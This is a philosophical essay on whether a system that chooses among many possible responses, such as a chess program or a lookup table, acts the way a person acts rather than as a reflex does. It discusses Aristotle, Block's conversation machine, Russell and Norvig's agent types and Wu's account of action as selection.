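# Does choosing among options amount to agency? Reflexes, voluntary action and game-playing systems

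## Reflexes, voluntary actions and options: the terms of the question

Agency is the capacity to act, and philosophers, physiologists and computer scientists disagree about what has it. When a doctor taps a patient just below the kneecap, the lower leg swings forward. Later the same patient kicks a ball with much the same swing of the leg. Almost everyone agrees that the kick is an action and that the knee jerk is not. A chess program is harder to classify. It receives its opponent's move and outputs one of the thirty or so replies that the rules allow. Like the person, it has several moves to pick from, but a given input sets off a given output, as in the knee jerk. The dispute is over whether the number of available moves matters to agency if the input determines the output.

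The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives a general definition of an agent as a being with the capacity to act. This is a modest requirement, since a dog that fetches a stick may act without being morally responsible for anything. Whether a system has conscious experiences is also a separate question from whether it does things.

### Reflex and voluntary movement

A reflex is a response that a stimulus triggers without involving the creature's goals or decisions. Clarac (2005), in *The History of Reflexes Part 1*, reports that dictionaries also describe the response as automatic and following after a very short delay. The anatomy of the knee jerk explains its speed. Tapping the tendon stretches the thigh muscle attached to it. Sensory fibres in the muscle then carry a signal to the spinal cord, where they connect directly to the motor neurons that make the same muscle contract.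 Physiologists call this pathway monosynaptic because the signal crosses only one junction between nerve cells. The reflex does not require consciousness, according to the clinical review *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* (2025).

A voluntary action is something a creature does, rather than something that happens in it or to it. Accounts disagree about what separates the two, and physiologists mostly work from a list of features. Arthur Prochazka lists the usual ones in *What do reflex and voluntary mean?* (Prochazka, Clarac, Loeb and colleagues, 2000). People can suppress their voluntary movements, are conscious of them and start them without a prompt. These movements also tend to be complex, learned and hard to predict, whereas reflexes tend to be simple, innate and predictable. Prochazka and four fellow physiologists hoped to agree on definitions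 at a workshop in 1998 but failed. Some of them defined voluntary movement by consciousness and suppressibility. Others regarded all behaviour as an interplay of sensing and moving, and used its complexity to decide which label applies. Prochazka himself concluded that hardly any movement has all the features of either category.

The physiologists' disagreement also applies to the chess program. A physiologist who judges actions by their complexity has some reason to class the program's moves as voluntary, since they are complex and its opponents often fail to predict them. There is very little reason to do so if the criteria are whether an action is conscious and can be suppressed.

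Another version of the suppressibility test explicitly mentions choice. *The psychology of volition* (2013) counts a movement as voluntary if a person can deliberately choose, just by thinking, whether to make it. Nobody can contract a pupil that way, or stop it contracting in bright light. Blinking lies in between, since we can blink at will but cannot hold back the blink that follows a puff of air. Neuroscientists sometimes use a different criterion. *Action Initiation in the Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2013) counts behaviour as voluntary when the stimulus conditions do not uniquely specify an appropriate action. The chess program meets this criterion if the stimulus conditions are only the position on the board, which leaves thirty moves available. It may not meet the criterion if the conditions also include the program, since the position and the program together may leave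 only one move.

### Aristotle on the voluntary and on choice

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes two ways an act can fail to be voluntary, which talk of options tends to conflate. An act is compelled when its origin lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. An act is also involuntary when the person does it in ignorance of the particular circumstances and regrets it, as when a man who means only to show how a catapult works accidentally fires it. An act is voluntary when it originates in the agent, who is aware of the particular circumstances. Aristotle argues that this includes acts done from anger or appetite, because otherwise no child or animal would ever act voluntarily.

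(The knee jerk fits this scheme awkwardly. The hammer comes from outside, but the patient's own nerves and muscles produce the swing, so it is not much like being carried by the wind.)

Aristotle treated choice as narrower than voluntary action. He defined it as deliberate desire of things in our own power, and held that it requires reason. In his account of deliberation, a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. She considers by what means she could do it, prefers the easiest and best if there are several, and works back until she reaches a step she can take now. Children and animals, in his view, act voluntarily but without choice, as do adults who act on the spur of the moment.

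For Aristotle, then, a creature can act voluntarily without having compared any alternatives. Chess programs raise the opposite question of whether something can compare alternatives without acting voluntarily. Many of them search, meaning that they work out where possible moves lead and compare the results before moving, which looks much like the doctor's reasoning about means. But Aristotelian choice is a kind of desire, and everything chosen is also voluntary, so comparison alone would not have been enough for him. His usage shifts in Book VI, where he reserves the word "action" for what originates in choice and denies that the lower animals have any share in it. Most of the modern debate uses the word more broadly.

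Aristotle took up voluntary action because people praise and blame one another for it, and responsibility is still the most familiar thing that depends on whether someone acted. On Carron's reading, he thought it appropriate to praise and blame even children and animals for what they cause through their own conscious activity. The question arises in court when a murder defendant claims to have been in an altered state of mind. Showing that the defendant acted does not settle the case, since a person can act and still have an excuse, but if nobody acted there is nothing to excuse. More recently, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and co-authors proposed in a 2024 report on AI welfare that some forms of agency bear on moral status, that is, whether a being's interests matter for its own sake. If they are right, whether a program acts affects what people may owe to it, as well as who answers for its effects.

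### Two questions and two ways of judging

Asking whether the knee, the kicker or the program acts raises two problems, which the philosopher Hong Yu Wong (2025) separates in *Interrogating artificial agency*. The problem of action is to distinguish behaviour that exercises a system's agency from behaviour that merely happens to the system. The problem of agenthood is to determine whether the system can act at all.

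The patient's case raises only the problem of action, because nobody doubts that she is an agent. The doctor wants to know whether this swing of the leg was her doing. With the chess program, agenthood itself is in doubt, and Wong argues that this problem comes first, because a system that cannot act has no behaviour that could be an exercise of agency. One could still separate the moves the program computed normally from those a faulty circuit produced. Wong considers a similar pair and warns that the contrast does not show the normal output to be active in any substantial way. He also admits that the two problems depend on each other, since nobody can judge whether a system is an agent without some idea of which parts of its core behaviour might count as actions.

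Philosophers have mostly skipped the problem of agenthood because they began with healthy adult humans. The standard conception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, explains action in terms of intentional action, which it connects closely with acting for a reason. If you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar you did not know about, alerting him is still something you did, because you turned on the light intentionally. This approach works well for people, but Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. Such a theory describes chess programs, worms and infants by what they lack compared with healthy adults.

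Wong describes two ways to find out whether an unfamiliar system is an agent. In the architectural approach, the investigator works like a physiologist. She studies how clear cases of agents are organised inside and looks for the same organisation elsewhere. It might be a faculty of reason, central control over the limbs, or a living body that maintains itself. In the behavioural approach, she works like a field biologist who meets a new species and can only observe its behaviour. She considers whether the system behaves as if it were acting, or whether she can make sense of it only by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

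Investigators who judge agency by a system's architecture tend to favour the kinds of organisation they already know, and may exclude others without any argument that those could not support agency. Those who judge by behaviour ascribe agency too widely. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people readily treat moving geometric shapes as agents. Wong concludes that an assessment needs both kinds of evidence. By that standard he doubts that ChatGPT is an agent, but he does not rule out artificial agency. He adds that if researchers found no plausible internal basis for a system's apparent agency, they would stop regarding it as an agent, however well it behaved. Someone who holds that the right behaviour is all there is to agency would reject that claim.

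### What computer science calls an agent

Computer scientists require much less of an agent. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They distinguish the agent function, which maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, from the agent program, which is the concrete implementation of that function. The agent function is much the same as a policy, the rule by which a system goes from its input, such as a board position, to its output, such as a move.

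Their toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. An engineer could implement this with a few lines of code or with a lookup table, which stores the output for each input instead of computing it. Both devices would clean in exactly the same way. A lookup table for chess is physically impossible because it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, but in principle two systems can share a policy and work very differently inside, and their behaviour alone would not distinguish them.

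Russell and Norvig classify agent programs by how they work internally, using an automated taxi as an example. A simple reflex agent responds to its current input by fixed rules, such as braking when the car in front brakes. A model-based reflex agent also acts by rule, but it keeps track of things it cannot currently sense. For instance, it may need the previous camera frame to detect that two red lights have just come on.

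The larger step comes with goal-based agents. At a junction the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the correct choice depends on the destination, not on the junction alone. A goal-based program works out where each option would lead and selects one that gets the passenger there. Russell and Norvig regard this as fundamentally different from following condition-action rules, because it involves considering the future. A goal-based taxi also changes its driving when it is given a new destination, whereas a programmer would have to replace the reflex taxi's rules about when to turn.

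Utility-based agents go further and score outcomes by degree, so that a quick, safe route beats a slow one that also arrives. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set out the standard arithmetic. For each possible action *i*, the agent multiplies the probability *p* of each outcome *j* by its utility *U* and adds up the results:

*E*ᵢ = Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ *U*ᵢⱼ

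Suppose that rain is 80% likely, that exercise is worth 5 and that getting wet is worth −10. Walking to work then scores −5 in the rain and 5 in the dry, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. Taking the bus is better if its expected utility is above −3. A chess program that looks ahead and scores the resulting positions is close to this kind of agent. Learning agents are last on the list, though learning is more an addition to the other types than a separate type, since it improves the components an agent already has.

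All of these are agents by definition, including the thermostat that Adlam and colleagues give as an example of a simple reflex agent. Calling a chess program an agent in this sense therefore does not settle whether it acts. Wong objects that Russell and Norvig assume artificial agency without defending it. The objection is fair if their definition is supposed to answer the philosophical question, but they say that they mean "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a division of the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could even view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that this would not help us understand the calculator.

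### Three senses of "option"

The rungs differ in what happens to the alternatives before one of them becomes the output. To say that a system "has many options" can mean any of the following:

- It has many *legal options*: the rules or the situation permit many moves, whether or not the system registers them.
- It has many *represented options*: the system itself models many moves and compares them before it moves.
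- It has many *causally open options*: given its complete present state and the laws of nature, there are many moves that it could still make.

White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game, so the opening move is a convenient test. The table assumes that the knee and the programs are deterministic.

| Case | Legal options | Represented options | Causally open options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee after the tap | Several: the leg is free to swing or stay still | None | One |
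| Program that reads its opening move from a lookup table | 20 | None | One |
| Program that searches before its opening move | 20 | Up to 20 | One |
| Person choosing an opening move | 20 | The few she considers | Disputed |

The columns vary independently. A player short of time may overlook a legal rook move and so never represent it. A beginner may consider castling after moving his king, and so represent an illegal move. An engineer could give the lookup-table program several causally open moves by wiring in a truly random physical process, but the program still wouldn't compare them.

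Theories of action differ over which kind of option matters. Adlam and colleagues require represented options. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. Their account neither requires nor rules out causally open options, since they argue that the selection may be deterministic or partly random, as long as it is not entirely random. Aristotle held that when the moving principle is in a man, it is in his power to do the thing or not to do it. Read strictly, this requires at least two causally open options, and a searching chess program with no source of chance has only one.

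## The argument that many reflexes do not add up to a voluntary action

A chess program with no source of chance and a knee after the tap each have one causally open option. Someone who thinks this likeness outweighs everything that separates the two can argue as follows:

1. A single link from a stimulus to a response, such as the knee jerk, is not a voluntary action.
2. Adding links, or adding possible responses, changes how many there are but not what kind of thing they make up.
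3. A game-playing system is a large set of such links, each leading from a position to a move.
4. So a game-playing system performs no voluntary action, however many moves it has available.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no single published source seems to state it in these steps. The online essay *Reflections in a Chessboard* comes nearest. It compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to a grandfather clock, and concludes that the outputs of such machines are "not actions at all, but reflections, reactions". *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) also denies that AI systems have agency, but for reasons unrelated to the number of possible responses. Rehak argues that agency requires, among other things, an intention of one's own and a possible alternative outcome, and that AI systems have neither because engineers set their goals and they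 behave deterministically. Wayne Wu, in *Movements of the Mind. Post 1*, draws almost the opposite lesson from reflexes, contrasting them with actions to show that acting means selecting among options.

Descartes made a similar argument earlier, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test*. He called reason a universal instrument, but thought that a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each thing it does. He concluded that no machine could in practice have enough of them to cope with everything in life, so it would eventually be revealed as a machine. The four steps lead to the stronger conclusion that even a machine that had enough arrangements and never failed would not be acting.

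### A table that plays noughts and crosses

Unlike a lookup table for chess, one for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) would fit easily on a phone. Each of the nine squares is blank or holds a cross or a nought, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Most of them can never occur, because the players take turns and stop as soon as one of them has three in a row. That leaves 5,478 reachable positions, including the empty board and all the finished games. A table that plays crosses and moves first needs entries only for unfinished positions in which it is crosses' turn. These have 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 marks on the board, and their numbers are

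1 + 72 + 756 + 1,372 + 222 = 2,423

The positions with six marks show how the counting works. There are 84 ways to place three crosses on nine squares and 20 ways to place three noughts on the remaining six, which makes 1,680 positions. In 160 of these the crosses already form a line, so the game would have ended before the third nought was placed. In another 148 the noughts have just won. Subtracting both groups leaves 1,372 positions in which the game is still going.

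A programmer could fill in the table by working backwards from the finished games and giving each position the best move available. The table would then play perfectly, and during a game the machine would only have to find the right row. (It could manage with far fewer rows. If it always opens in the centre, most of the 2,423 positions never come up in its games, and at most 633 entries are enough.)

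Suppose the table's entry for the empty board is "centre". The rules permit nine openings, so the table has nine legal options. The programmer could have entered any of them, since none loses against good play. The table has no represented options, because nothing in it models a corner opening or compares one with the centre. It has one causally open option, the centre, because the table as written can produce no other output for an empty board.

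The table also provides the best reason to accept that adding links changes only their number. The machine uses a single row on each turn. If someone deleted the other 2,422 rows, the opening move would be the same, so it is hard to see how those rows could make it an action. A knee with 2,423 tendons, each with its own reflex, would likewise just have more reflexes.

### Block's conversation machine and the deck of cards

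The best-known support for the argument is a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers who list every conversation two parties could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, since people can type only so much in an hour. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

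The machine is very simple. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

Such a machine could pass for a person, yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many courses on the philosophy of artificial intelligence start from this position. If the machine's random choices involve genuine chance, it often has several causally open replies, but having them doesn't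 make it any more intelligent.

Block wrote about intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason, and one of his own examples shows that action is a separate matter. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and continues like this. Jones looks like a genius until it turns out that he got the method from a comic book. His moves only echo other people's intelligence, as Block says the machine's replies do. But Jones still moves the pieces voluntarily. If a player can act while contributing no chess thinking, the fact that a table's replies are echoes isn't enough to show that it doesn't act.

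*Reflections in a Chessboard* applies the same idea to chess with a deck of cards. A chess master writes each possible position on the front of a card and the best reply on the back. Anyone can then "play" the deck by finding the card that matches the board and turning it over. The essay says that the deck is not playing chess, because it has no intention and no awareness of the game, and that Deep Blue is no different.

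Almost everyone will agree about the deck. But one reason for agreeing is that the deck does nothing and a person does all the looking up, which has nothing to do with links or their number. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker still. Deep Blue chose most of its moves by calculating ahead, and its engineers could not have found those moves themselves, so in most cases the machine was not passing on a chess master's choice.

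Block wouldn't have extended his verdict to every machine either. He expected engineers who made an intelligent machine to give it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he held that the machine's intelligence would then be its own. His example supports the argument only for tables.

### Can more links make a different kind of thing?

The claim that adding links changes only their number seems to commit the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that a whole must lack whatever its parts lack. A glass of water is liquid even though no single molecule in it is. Likewise, the fact that no single link is an action does not show that a system of links never acts.

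A careful defender can avoid the fallacy, because a whole does sometimes lack what each of its parts lacks. No number of zeros adds up to one, for example. The defender can say that the knee jerk is not an action because it lacks a particular ingredient, and that more links of the same sort do not supply any of it. This argument is better, but it requires the defender to name the ingredient. If the ingredient is a goal, perhaps no number of separate links would provide one. If it is the comparison of options, a set of links could provide it, as long as some of them feed into others.

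How the links are connected therefore matters more than how many there are. The rows of the table never interact, whereas water is liquid because its molecules slide past one another. The same molecules in separate jars would not be liquid. But connection alone can't be sufficient for voluntary action. Prochazka and colleagues mention eighteenth- and nineteenth-century studies which showed that a vertebrate's spinal cord can still generate movements such as locomotion after it is disconnected from the brain. Physiologists described these movements as automatic, even though walking takes a great deal of coordination among nerves and muscles.

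Number can also make a difference indirectly, by ruling out certain mechanisms. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that brings this out. For a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each, the "intelligence density" is

𝓘 = log₂ *m* / (*mb*)

The denominator is the size of the whole table. Each entry in the noughts-and-crosses table takes 19 bits, 15 for the board and four for the move, so its 2,423 entries take 46,037 bits. The density is therefore about 11.2 / 46,037, or 0.0002. Density falls as a table grows, because the table's size rises in proportion to the number of entries while the logarithm rises much more slowly. A table with one reply for every possible 100-word conversation, in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and have a density of effectively zero.

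No such table could physically be built. Block considered a similar objection, estimating that an hour's talk would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, and answered that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That answer is fair for his purposes, but a real machine that converses sensibly on any topic, or plays sound chess from any position, cannot be relying on a complete table. Somewhere between noughts and crosses and chess, there are too many positions to store an answer for each, so engineers must make the machine work the answers out. Here a difference in number brings a difference in kind, although a defender of the argument may still deny that it is the difference between a reflex and an action.

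### Is a program that computes still a set of links?

Suppose a short search program replaces the noughts-and-crosses table. For each empty square, it models placing a cross there, follows every line of play to the end of the game, and compares the results. If the programmer specifies how to settle ties, the program will give the same 2,423 answers as the table. Whether the program is still "a large set of links" depends on what that phrase means.

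Calling a program a set of links might mean only that it has a policy. The search program is a set of links in this sense, but so is anything whose output depends on its input and current state, including a person who deliberates for an hour, if determinism is true. The phrase might instead mean that the system stores each response beside its stimulus. The table does this, but the search program stores no response for any position. An engineer could make the search program lose on purpose by reversing how it scores results, but would have to write hundreds of new entries to make the table do the same.

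The argument's most serious weakness is probably that "a set of links" is ambiguous, and the argument needs the phrase to keep one meaning throughout. If it means just a policy, then every game program is a set of links, but there is little reason to believe that having a policy rules out acting, since deliberation might produce the responses. If it means a store of separate responses, it is quite plausible that enlarging the store never produces an action, but then the conclusion applies only to programs that look up their responses in a table.

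Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, contrasts reflexes with processing that uses internal stand-ins for features of the world, which helps describe what the search program has and the table lacks. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that still works when conditions change slightly, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. The search program's record of the board two moves ahead seems to meet these conditions. If an engineer altered the record during the calculation to show an extra nought, the program would compute its move as though that nought were there. The table registers the current board, but none of its states stands for a future one.

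Yetman argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also rely partly on representations, not just memorised look-up. Rehak denies that AI systems have internal representations of their situation, so the two disagree about something experiments can test. Even if Yetman is right, having representations isn't the same as acting, and Yetman takes no position on whether the models have beliefs or understanding.

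The computer scientist Drew McDermott questions the contrast in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). Suppose researchers had a working computational model of a human mind, and an automatic procedure turned it into a giant table of responses, so that nobody had to think up the replies one by one. McDermott argues that this table could simply be an "optimized" version of the original program, and that anyone who ascribes mental states to the program should also ascribe them to the table. He thinks people miss this because they compare a person with the trivial look-up routine instead of considering the table as a whole.

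On McDermott's view, either the table and the program both act or neither does. A defender of the four steps might welcome this, because if the table doesn't act, the program doesn't either. But an opponent can start from a program that does act and conclude that its table does too. It is also doubtful that converting a program into a table preserves agency. If an engineer fills in the table by running the search program once, the program compares openings then, and they aren't compared again when the table plays a game. Someone who requires an agent to compare represented options can therefore count the program as an agent and exclude the table, even though their moves are identical.

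(Computation would not be enough for Block. He also describes a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. It looks nothing up, and he still thinks that it isn't intelligent.)

### Does the argument abolish human action too?

A neuron fires when the signals reaching it push it past a threshold, so one could make the same argument about brains. The firing of a single neuron is not a voluntary action, and adding more neurons does not change the kind of thing they make up. Since a brain is a large set of neurons, it would follow that no person ever acts voluntarily. Most people would reject one of these steps rather than accept that conclusion, and a step that fails for brains may also fail for programs.

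Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, accepts much of the conclusion for mental life. Wu's *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity* quotes him as saying that some people experience the movement from reasons to a decision as action when it is really a "rational reflex". Someone who wants to imagine a pink elephant specifies what to imagine and then waits for the image to arrive. Strawson compares this to throwing a dart, where the throw is an action but the dart's entering the board is not a further action. He thinks deliberation works in much the same way, with considerations for and against coming up automatically. The thinker's own part is mostly preparation, such as setting her mind to a problem or bringing it back when it wanders.

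Wu argues that Strawson's reasoning would rule out more actions than Strawson accepts. Setting one's mind to a problem may consist of picturing key words or rehearsing inferences, which Strawson has classed as automatic. The same reasoning would rule out bodily action. When someone reaches for a glass, she doesn't decide on the path of her hand, its acceleration or the force of her grip. Her intention to reach came from deliberation, which on Strawson's view was automatic too. If automatic processes are everywhere in human behaviour, acting means exercising control, and nothing automatic is under control, then nobody ever acts. Wu takes this result as proof that the reasoning contains a mistake.

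Wu's solution is to apply "automatic" and "controlled" to features of an action instead of to whole processes. A person's reach for a glass is controlled in the respects she intends, such as being a reach for that glass, and automatic in the others. A pianist practises a difficult passage until her left hand plays it automatically, so that she can play the piece as she intends. If Wu is right, an event with many automatic features can still be an action, because an intention controls some of its other features. This undermines the claim that reflex-like components can only make a larger collection of reflexes.

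Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, objects that Strawson sets too high a standard for control. Someone who sets out to divide 1,216 by 8 doesn't intend to think "152", since she wouldn't need to do the sum if she already knew the answer. She intends to find the answer and then finds it, and Seli thinks it is unreasonable to demand more direct control than that. He also distrusts Strawson's report that thinking feels like waiting for thoughts to arrive, because a person's beliefs about agency may alter how acting feels. He cites an experiment by Lynn and colleagues in which participants who had read essays against free will showed a weaker tendency to perceive their actions and their effects as close together in time. The experiment involved bodily actions, so it only indirectly supports a claim about thinking.

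In *Attention as Selection for Action*, Aaron Henry raises a related problem for Wu, who holds that a person acts on something by attending to it. If attending is itself an action, it seems to require an earlier act of attending, and so on without end. If attending is a reflex, the agent seems to have no role. Henry believes Wu's account can be developed to escape this dilemma, but the regress is still a problem for anyone who says that actions can never come from things that are not actions. If every action required an earlier action, nobody could begin to act. So if people do act, some events that are not actions must together produce one.

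### Replies that would spare people

A defender of the argument who wants to deny action to programs but not to people can say that people are more than sets of links. *Reflections in a Chessboard* does so by giving the chess master a rational soul. Prochazka and colleagues observe that many people, perhaps most, believe that there is more to the mind than the workings of the brain, and assume that free will and choice lie behind human actions. This view would exempt people from the argument, but it would also make the argument unnecessary. If a machine cannot act because it has no soul, it doesn't matter whether it resembles a heap of reflexes or how many moves it can make.

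Another reply is that a person facing a choice has several causally open options, while a program has only one. Randomness can't make the difference, since Block's machine picks replies at random, and Rehak points out that ChatGPT's outputs vary only because its developers built random parameters into it. Defenders of this reply need a kind of openness that is neither determined nor merely random, and they have to show that people have it. Antonia Peacocke (2024), in *Problems for Selection Problems*, holds that causes necessitate some intentional actions. If so, people can act with only one causally open option.

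Another reply, which needs less metaphysics, is that human brains have the right organisation. Block gives a version of it when he considers whether people might work like his machine, and answers that common sense and the experimental evidence from cognitive psychology both count heavily against the idea. People come up with replies that nobody recorded in their heads in advance, so a brain is not a table of stored responses. But the search program isn't one either, and a defender who relies on organisation has given up the claim that links can only add up to more links. The remaining questions are which organisation matters and whether any program has it.

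Rehak's point about goals could separate people from programs even if the two were organised similarly, because engineers decide what a chess program tries to achieve. But people did not choose to feel hunger or fear pain either. Block remarks that human intelligence is no less our own even if our parents' efforts mainly produced it, and anyone defending Rehak's point would have to explain why the same is not true of a machine's goals.

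## The view that acting is selecting among options

If how links are connected matters more than how many there are, a theory of action has to explain which connections turn a set of responses into something a creature does. Wayne Wu answers that a creature acts when it settles on one of several things it could do. On this view, the chess program's thirty possible replies do matter, because without alternatives there would be nothing to settle.

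### Two balls and two legs

Wu starts with a person who sees a football and a basketball and could kick either ball with either leg. Two inputs and two responses give her four possible actions:

| Input | Response: left leg | Response: right leg |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the football | Kicks the football with her left leg | Kicks the football with her right leg |
| Sees the basketball | Kicks the basketball with her left leg | Kicks the basketball with her right leg |

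She can perform only one of the four at a time, and if nothing settles which one, she does nothing. Wu calls the set of pairings her behavioural space. The need to settle on one pairing is the Many-Many Problem, the most familiar form of what he now calls the Selection Problem. *n* inputs and *m* responses allow up to *n* × *m* pairings. There can also be just one input. In a review of Wu's book *Movements of the Mind*, Taylor describes someone who sees a cup of coffee and could drink from it or throw it across the room.

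Strictly speaking, the inputs are the person's own mental states. A third ball behind her back adds nothing to her behavioural space, because she does not perceive it. The responses can be mental too. To recall the capital of Germany, she has to draw on her memories of Germany and not those of France.

Wu argues that people would have to select among options even if their brains could process everything at once. Someone who could work out all four kicks together would still have to settle on one, since she cannot kick both balls with both legs.

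These options are more than legal options, because the person must perceive the balls. They need not be represented options in the full sense, since she can kick the football without first picturing and comparing four kicks. It is less clear whether the other three kicks must be causally open, and several objections to Wu depend on this.

In *Prècis of Movements of the Mind*, Wu uses the word "bias", with no negative connotation, for an internal factor that gives one possible action priority over others and, if the person performs that action, explains why it occurred. An intention to kick the football with the left leg is a bias, and so is an emotion. In an example that Taylor discusses, someone knows that her anger at a person is unjustified and resolves to be nice, but lashes out at an innocent comment. A habit can also override an intention, as when a driver who means to turn left to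 buy milk turns right at the lights because that is her usual way home.

Wu treats an intention as a part of the action that shapes how the rest unfolds, whereas many philosophers think of it as an earlier event that causes the action. He therefore thinks a theory of action should describe what an action is made of rather than what came before it.

### The argument from reflexes

Wu claims that the contrast between reflexes and actions entails that every action solves a Selection Problem. His reasoning can be reconstructed as follows:

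1. A reflex is not an action.
2. If an input can lead to only one response, that response is a reflex.
3. So whenever someone acts, more than one pairing of input and response was possible.
4. She cannot carry out all the possible pairings at once, so one of them has to win out if she is to do anything.
5. So every action solves a Selection Problem.

He regards the conclusion as a necessary truth about action, which would hold for any possible agent. For readers who doubt this, he also offers the weaker claim that most of the actions philosophers care about solve Selection Problems. This is much easier to accept, but it would not show that a system without a Selection Problem cannot act.

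Step 2 is the controversial one, and it is easy to confuse with its converse, the claim that a reflex allows only one response. The knee jerk makes the converse plausible, but the converse would not support the conclusion. Even if every reflex has only one possible response and no reflex is an action, some actions might have only one possible response. The same reasoning would show that no fish lives in water, since all whales live in water and no whale is a fish.

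Wu does seem to accept step 2. In the online discussion of Henry's paper, he says that if the laws of nature left someone unable to do otherwise, he would consider the behaviour a reflex. He suspects such cases are uncommon, because the brain and its surroundings contain a lot of random noise.

Peacocke thinks the contrast with reflexes establishes neither of the claims Wu needs, that actions must solve Selection Problems and that reflexes do not solve them.

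### Control and automaticity in the same action

Wu's theory of automaticity starts from three claims that are hard to hold together:

- Intentional actions show control.
- Intentional actions are full of automaticity.
- Control and automaticity are incompatible.

Psychologists often divide mental processes into controlled and automatic ones, so an action that is both seems contradictory. Wu avoids the contradiction, as he does with reaching for a glass, by applying the terms to an action's features. On his account, a feature is controlled if the agent intends it and automatic if she doesn't. The third claim then means only that one feature cannot be both at the same time. The same applies to imagining. Someone who intends to imagine a pink elephant may imagine it facing left without intending it to face either way.

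If a chess program has no intentions, every feature of its moves is automatic by this definition. The program might still act, because Wu accepts that people sometimes act without intending what they do, like the driver who turns right. Calling a machine automatic in his sense means only that its intentions don't explain what it does, which is trivially true if it has none.

In another review of *Movements of the Mind*, Shepherd agrees that this is one way to remove the contradiction, but questions whether it is the only way to understand control. He thinks research on skill has found several dimensions of control and automaticity, which a single technical definition may not capture.

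### Wanting one thing and rejecting the others

McGinn, in *Action as Selection*, also holds that actions are selections, but he locates the selecting in desire. According to the causal theory of action, a person's beliefs and desires cause her actions in the same way that a car causes a bridge to collapse, but McGinn objects that the car does not choose among alternatives. Someone who considers sushi, pizza and curry for dinner and settles on sushi has a single desire, for sushi and *not* pizza or curry, and rejecting the alternatives is part of its content. McGinn concludes that reflexes are not free, since nobody considered and rejected an alternative to them.

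McGinn's account therefore requires that the alternatives occur to the agent, but not that prior causes leave more than one of them possible. On his view, a diner still selects sushi even if her upbringing and mood made it inevitable that she would want it. He offers the account as an improvement on compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even if causes determine it.

McGinn's claim that desire always involves considering an array of alternatives is probably too strong. A thirsty person may drink the glass of water in front of her without thinking of anything else she could do. McGinn could answer that the alternative was not drinking, but he would have to show that she considered it. He could also say that she acted, but not freely, since his remark about reflexes concerns freedom. Considering alternatives would then be required for free action, and action alone would require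 less.

### Selecting without acting

Selection is very common. Wu gives the example of a machine that sorts gum balls by size, and notes that even a single neuron is selective, since it responds to some stimuli and not others. Neither performs an intentional action, so he requires the inputs to be states of a subject, such as perceptions, memories and thoughts, and to guide the response. A person who is shoved moves because of the shove, but the shove doesn't guide her movement the way the sight of a ball guides a kick.

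Even with these restrictions, the theory seems to count too much as action. Wu classes a tune popping into someone's head as unintentional behaviour, because a stored memory has led to a conscious experience and so the person has taken one path through her behavioural space. Most people would say that the tune happened to her.

*A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* raises the same difficulty about attention. Suppose someone is watching traffic when a bright advertisement flashes. Her attention briefly shifts to it, without her eyes moving, then returns to the cars. This kind of shift takes only 100 to 120 milliseconds, while a deliberate one takes about 300, and people usually can't suppress it even when they know it will interfere with what they are doing. Wu holds that attention always selects something for a response, so he has to say what the response is here. His candidates include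 turning towards the stimulus, thinking about it and keeping its image in mind. The paper objects that none of these has to happen, and that they seem passive when they do happen in this way.

Wu could reply that he is using "action" more broadly than most people do. In the discussion with Henry, he concedes that his usage may be a bit idiosyncratic, and he speaks of "passive actions". But a broader sense of "action" is less useful for distinguishing the kick from the knee jerk. If having a tune in one's head is an action, a chess program could act in the same sense without doing anything voluntarily.

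A blink caused by a puff of air illustrates Peacocke's doubt about reflexes. The person feels the puff and could respond in various ways, such as by complaining or turning her head, but her eye closes. One response seems to have won out over several others, which is how Wu describes an action.

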